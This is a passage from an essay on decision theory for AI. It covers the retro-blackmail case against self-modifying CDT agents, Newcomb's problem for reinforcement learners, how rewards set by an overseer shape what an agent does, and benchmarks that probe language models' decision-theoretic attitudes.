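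A CDT agent that foresees this can protect itself if it acts before he obtains its source code. It rewrites itself so that it will never pay, and he leaves it alone after reading the new code. In the retro blackmail case, he already has the agent's original code. The agent can still install a patch that makes it refuse to pay, but he knows this and uses the original code to predict whether it will install the patch.

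| | The researcher's prediction: it installs the patch | The researcher's prediction: it declines |
|---|---|---|
| Agent installs the patch | Loses nothing | Loses $150 million |
| Agent declines | Loses nothing | Loses $100 million |

A CDT agent reasons that nothing it does now can affect what he concludes from the old code. If he expects it to install the patch, he won't release the virus and the patch makes no difference. If he expects it to decline, he will release the virus and the patch costs an extra $50 million. Declining is therefore never worse and sometimes better. If *s* is the agent's credence that he expects it to install the patch, it values avoiding the patch at (1 − *s*) × $50 million.

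Soares and Fallenstein note that the agent could consistently be certain that he expects it to decline. It would then pay $49 million to stop someone from installing the patch. After also paying the ransom, it would lose a total of $149 million, while an agent whose original code would lead it to install the patch would lose nothing.

The advantage of refusing doesn't depend on perfect prediction. Suppose the researcher always attacks agents that would pay, and with probability *e* mistakenly attacks an agent that would refuse. The policy of refusing then costs $150 million × *e* on average, and the policy of paying costs $100 million, so refusing is cheaper as long as *e* is below two-thirds.

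The case is a good argument against building a CDT agent and trusting it to improve itself. Soares and Fallenstein use it that way, in reply to the suggestion that an intelligent system could work out the right decision theory on its own. It is a weaker argument against Garfinkel's claim. Unlike her machine, an engineer who writes the original code acts before the researcher reads it, so by CDT's standard she should write code that would install the patch, which avoids the trap.

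The engineer would face the same problem as the machine if someone had predicted her design before she began work, or if another engineer with the same training were building the machine's opponent. A supporter of CDT would treat those earlier predictions and similarities as fixed, but a supporter of EDT or FDT might not. During the discussion, Garfinkel became less sure that the theories agree about AI design. He still thought they all recommend building one-boxers, and building twins that cooperate when the same designer makes both, but he accepted that they might recommend different designs where distant agents could cooperate without causal contact.

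Bensinger thought these results also counted against CDT as a theory. He argued that someone who has accepted son of CDT already acts like an updateless agent in many future problems, and might as well become one completely to avoid the arbitrary cutoff date. Garfinkel answered that an ugly decision procedure is weak evidence against the standard that recommends it. The blackmail case therefore matters more for deciding what to build than for deciding which choice is rational.

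### Research that nobody plans to install

Bensinger said MIRI studied decision theory mainly to understand how decision-making works, and that putting the right theory into an AI system had never been its main reason. CDT and EDT give strange and inconsistent advice in some problems, which the researchers took as a sign of large holes in our understanding. They thought filling those holes might clarify how any system that pursues goals operates. They were less worried that someone would mistakenly believe CDT and program it into a machine. They would be fine with good reasoning arising in an AI by accident, as long as the system was safe and people could still understand the parts that matter for safety.

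On this account, the procedure is a test of understanding, even though no machine could run it. Someone who can define the best action in a world with copies of the agent and predictors of its behavior is presumably no longer confused about what "could have done otherwise" means for a program. Bensinger also thought that writing theories as algorithms had helped researchers find out what the theories recommend and led them to study how an agent should reason about mathematical facts it hasn't yet worked out.

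Garfinkel agreed that the aim was worthwhile but doubted that the academic debate would contribute much to it. He pointed out that claims about what is rational don't usually have consequences for mathematics or science. If someone proved that hedonistic utilitarianism is the true moral theory, computer scientists would learn little about how decisions work. His point is persuasive when the question is whether R_CDT is true, but less so when it is what follows if a program returns a different output, since the failed search for proofs taught people something about programs whether or not anyone *should* take one box.

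Some researchers in related areas admit that their formal tools may be of limited use for machine learning systems, whose developers train them without specifying how they reason. These developers have to find out which decision procedure, if any, the training has produced before they can compare it with an ideal one, whereas a designer who wrote the procedure line by line could compare it directly.

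### What reinforcement learning converges to

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns to choose actions that earn more. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) shows that whether such a system learns to take one box depends on what the predictor responds to, even though one-boxers get rich.

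Bell and colleagues start with self-driving cars. Suppose a car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and nobody else on the road knows which it has chosen. Careful days may turn out better because fewer accidents make up for slower trips. But if the manufacturer then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers will learn to cut in front of them. The results now depend on the car's policy as well as its action at a given moment. Bell and colleagues cite reports of drivers bullying timid self-driving cars like this.

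Their version of Newcomb's problem uses smaller rewards. The predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability with which the agent takes one box. A full box is worth 10, and taking both boxes adds 5. If *p* is the probability that the agent takes one box, the average rewards are:

One box: 10*p*

Two boxes: 10*p* + 5

The whole policy: (*p* × 10*p*) + ((1 − *p*) × (10*p* + 5)) = 5 + 5*p*

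| How often the agent takes one box | Average reward when it takes one | Average reward when it takes two | Average reward overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Never | – | 5 | 5 |

An agent that starts in the top row gets 5 more whenever it takes both boxes, so it learns to do this more often. The predictor then fills the box less often, and both averages fall. Taking both boxes is still better by 5, so the agent continues down the table until it always takes both. Its average reward has fallen from 9.5 to 5, even though it learned correctly from its experience at every step. If it had always taken one box, it would have earned 10.

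Bell and colleagues study agents that estimate the value of each action and eventually choose almost only the actions with the highest estimates. They prove that if such an agent settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the agent takes under it is at least as good as the alternatives, given how the environment responds to that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes.

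A ratifiable policy can be the best one, though. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the agent's policy, the best policy is to choose each move equally often, and some of these learners find it. In other problems, a learner may settle on a poor policy even though a better one is also ratifiable. Suppose two players who share a policy each get 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. An agent that has settled on *b* gets 1 from it and nothing when it occasionally tries *a*, so it stays with *b*.

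Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the best policy is to go to each city half the time, because Death can then find the man only half the time. One common type of learner chooses the action that currently looks best, except in experiments that become rarer over time, so it can't settle on going to each city half the time. When it favors Damascus, Aleppo begins to look better, and vice versa, so it keeps switching.

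The theorem about strict ratifiability applies only to agents that keep experimenting. An agent that stopped trying two boxes early enough could go on taking one box forever, because it would never discover the extra 5. It would then have the best policy because its learning was incomplete.

What the agent learns also depends on how the predictor works. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomize in a way she fails to foresee. Bell and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary learning problem, so standard methods work and the agent learns to take one box. They think their own version is more realistic for AI, because someone with a program's source code may know the probabilities it uses without knowing which action it will pick. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*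 (2016) reported an earlier experiment in which basic reinforcement learners facing Newcomb's problem learned the act with the highest expected utility.

The same learning algorithm therefore behaves like CDT when the environment responds to its probabilities and like EDT when the environment responds to its acts, although nobody programmed it to follow either theory. An observer who saw the agent in only one of these environments could easily mispredict its behavior in the other.

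An agent's behavior can also depend on how its reward is calculated. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to maximize its score from an overseer, who bases the score on expected utility. Two decision theories affect what the agent does: the one it uses to pursue a high score and the one the overseer uses to calculate the score. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the overseer sees only which boxes the agent takes and applies CDT's formula with a fixed credence that box B is full. Taking both boxes always scores $1,000 more, so even an EDT agent takes both. If the overseer uses EDT's formula instead, even a CDT agent takes only one box. But if the overseer opens the boxes and awards the money inside, the agent itself faces Newcomb's problem, and its own theory determines what it does.

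Researchers are also working on different kinds of learner. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) argues that neither CDT nor EDT accurately captures the causal structure of Newcomb's problem. If such learners become common, predictions about trained systems will have to account for them too, since the theorem by Bell and colleagues covers only agents that estimate the value of each action.

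### Testing language models

Language models learn mainly by predicting text, much of it written by people, and developers then train them further. They can discuss Newcomb's problem, so researchers can ask them about it directly. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) measures how similar two agents are by the proportion of multiple-choice questions about such problems that they answer the same way. Two agents that answer at random agree about 34.1% of the time, so 80% agreement is about 70% of the way from chance to complete agreement.

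The set labels some questions as tests of attitude and others as tests of capability. One attitude question asks what an agent should do in a prisoner's dilemma against its exact copy, when it moves first but the copy can't see its move. CDT recommends a different move than EDT and FDT do, so the answer gives some indication of which theory a model favors. A capability question asks whether someone about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes should buy and wear a sleep mask. This tests whether a model can work out what a theory implies. An EDT agent takes both boxes if it sees that they are full, but only one if it can't see them. If the predictor takes the mask into account, wearing it raises the agent's expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000. A CDT agent gains nothing from the mask, because it takes both boxes either way.

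The labels aren't always reliable. Another question is whether waking up late causes heart attacks when a gene causes both. The set labels this as a question of attitude, but followers of CDT and EDT should both say no. They disagree about whether to avoid an act that is evidence of a bad gene, not about whether the act causes the disease.

The main claim of *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* is that signals of similarity can induce cooperation. With the payoffs in Soares and Fallenstein's twin game, an agent that expects the other player to match its choice with probability *m* gets 2*m* on average if it cooperates and 3 − 2*m* if it defects. Under EDT, it should cooperate if *m* is above 75%. A CDT agent defects however similar the other player is, so models that cooperate more with similar partners are not behaving like CDT agents.

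They may not be following EDT either. People are often kinder to those who resemble them, and a model could have picked up the same habit from human writing. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by changing the payoffs. If a lone defector gets 5 instead of 3, the threshold for cooperation rises from 75% to about 83%. A model that reasons from evidence should then need a higher degree of similarity to cooperate, while one that merely favors similar models might not. This test would also require an estimate of *m*, because two models that agree on 80% of the questions may not make the same move in 80% of games.

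The way researchers describe the options can also make it unclear what they are measuring. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) studies changing a model's behavior by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, and one of the behaviors it uses is a tendency to take one box. To get contrasting answers, the researchers instruct a model to answer either as someone who trusts the predictor and cares about the long term, or as someone who doubts the predictor and wants an immediate, guaranteed reward.

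Neither description matches the dispute between the theories. A causal theorist can trust the predictor completely and care only about the long term, and still take both boxes. Someone who follows EDT may also take both boxes if they doubt the predictor enough. A model's answer of "one box" under these instructions may therefore reflect trust in the predictor or concern for the long term, rather than a view about evidence and causes. The same model is also told to play both parts, so its answer in one of them doesn't show what it would do when it has something at stake.

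### How much the limit reveals

In *Realism about rationality*, Ngo (2018) expressed his doubts by contrasting momentum with fitness, but in 2020 he added a note that a follow-up comment summarized his point better. The restated question is how much we can learn about the systems people actually build from the limit of arbitrarily high intelligence. Someone can accept that this limit has a short, exact description and still think we can learn little from it about any machine we will have to deal with.

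One reader supported Ngo with an example from computing. The ordinary method of multiplying two square tables of numbers takes time proportional to *n*³, where *n* is the number of rows. Faster methods take time proportional to about *n*²·⁸ but are more complicated, and the ones that take about *n*²·⁴ are more complicated still. So algorithms don't necessarily get simpler as they get better, and a system near the limit might be harder to describe than a mediocre one. Another reader replied that anyone who only needs a reasonably efficient method can use a simple one. A theory could likewise describe what all good reasoners achieve without describing how the best of them do it.

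Another comparison was with flight. Bird flight is extremely complicated, but engineers didn't have to understand most of it to build aircraft that are faster than birds and in some ways simpler. This suggests a clean theory could help people design an intelligent machine from the ground up. But a theory of wings doesn't predict where a particular bird will fly, and a trained system is more like the bird in this respect.

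Supporters of an ideal theory can answer that the comparison changes as systems improve. A poor chess program may lose in many ways, but a very strong one will nearly always find a forced win, and an observer can predict this without knowing how the program works. Similarly, a very intelligent agent should notice when its way of choosing loses it money, and correct it. This argument is strong for plain mistakes, such as paying repeatedly to trade in a circle, but weaker for Newcomb-like problems, where agents disagree about what counts as a mistake. A CDT agent that can improve itself becomes son of CDT, and it will pay to avoid the change that would have protected it from retro blackmail.

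More training doesn't remove the difficulty either. In the Newcomb problem that Bell and colleagues studied, a learner that compares single acts ends up taking both boxes and earning 5, however long it practices. With the same rewards and predictor, a learner that tried out whole policies and kept the one with the highest average reward would end up taking one box and earning 10.
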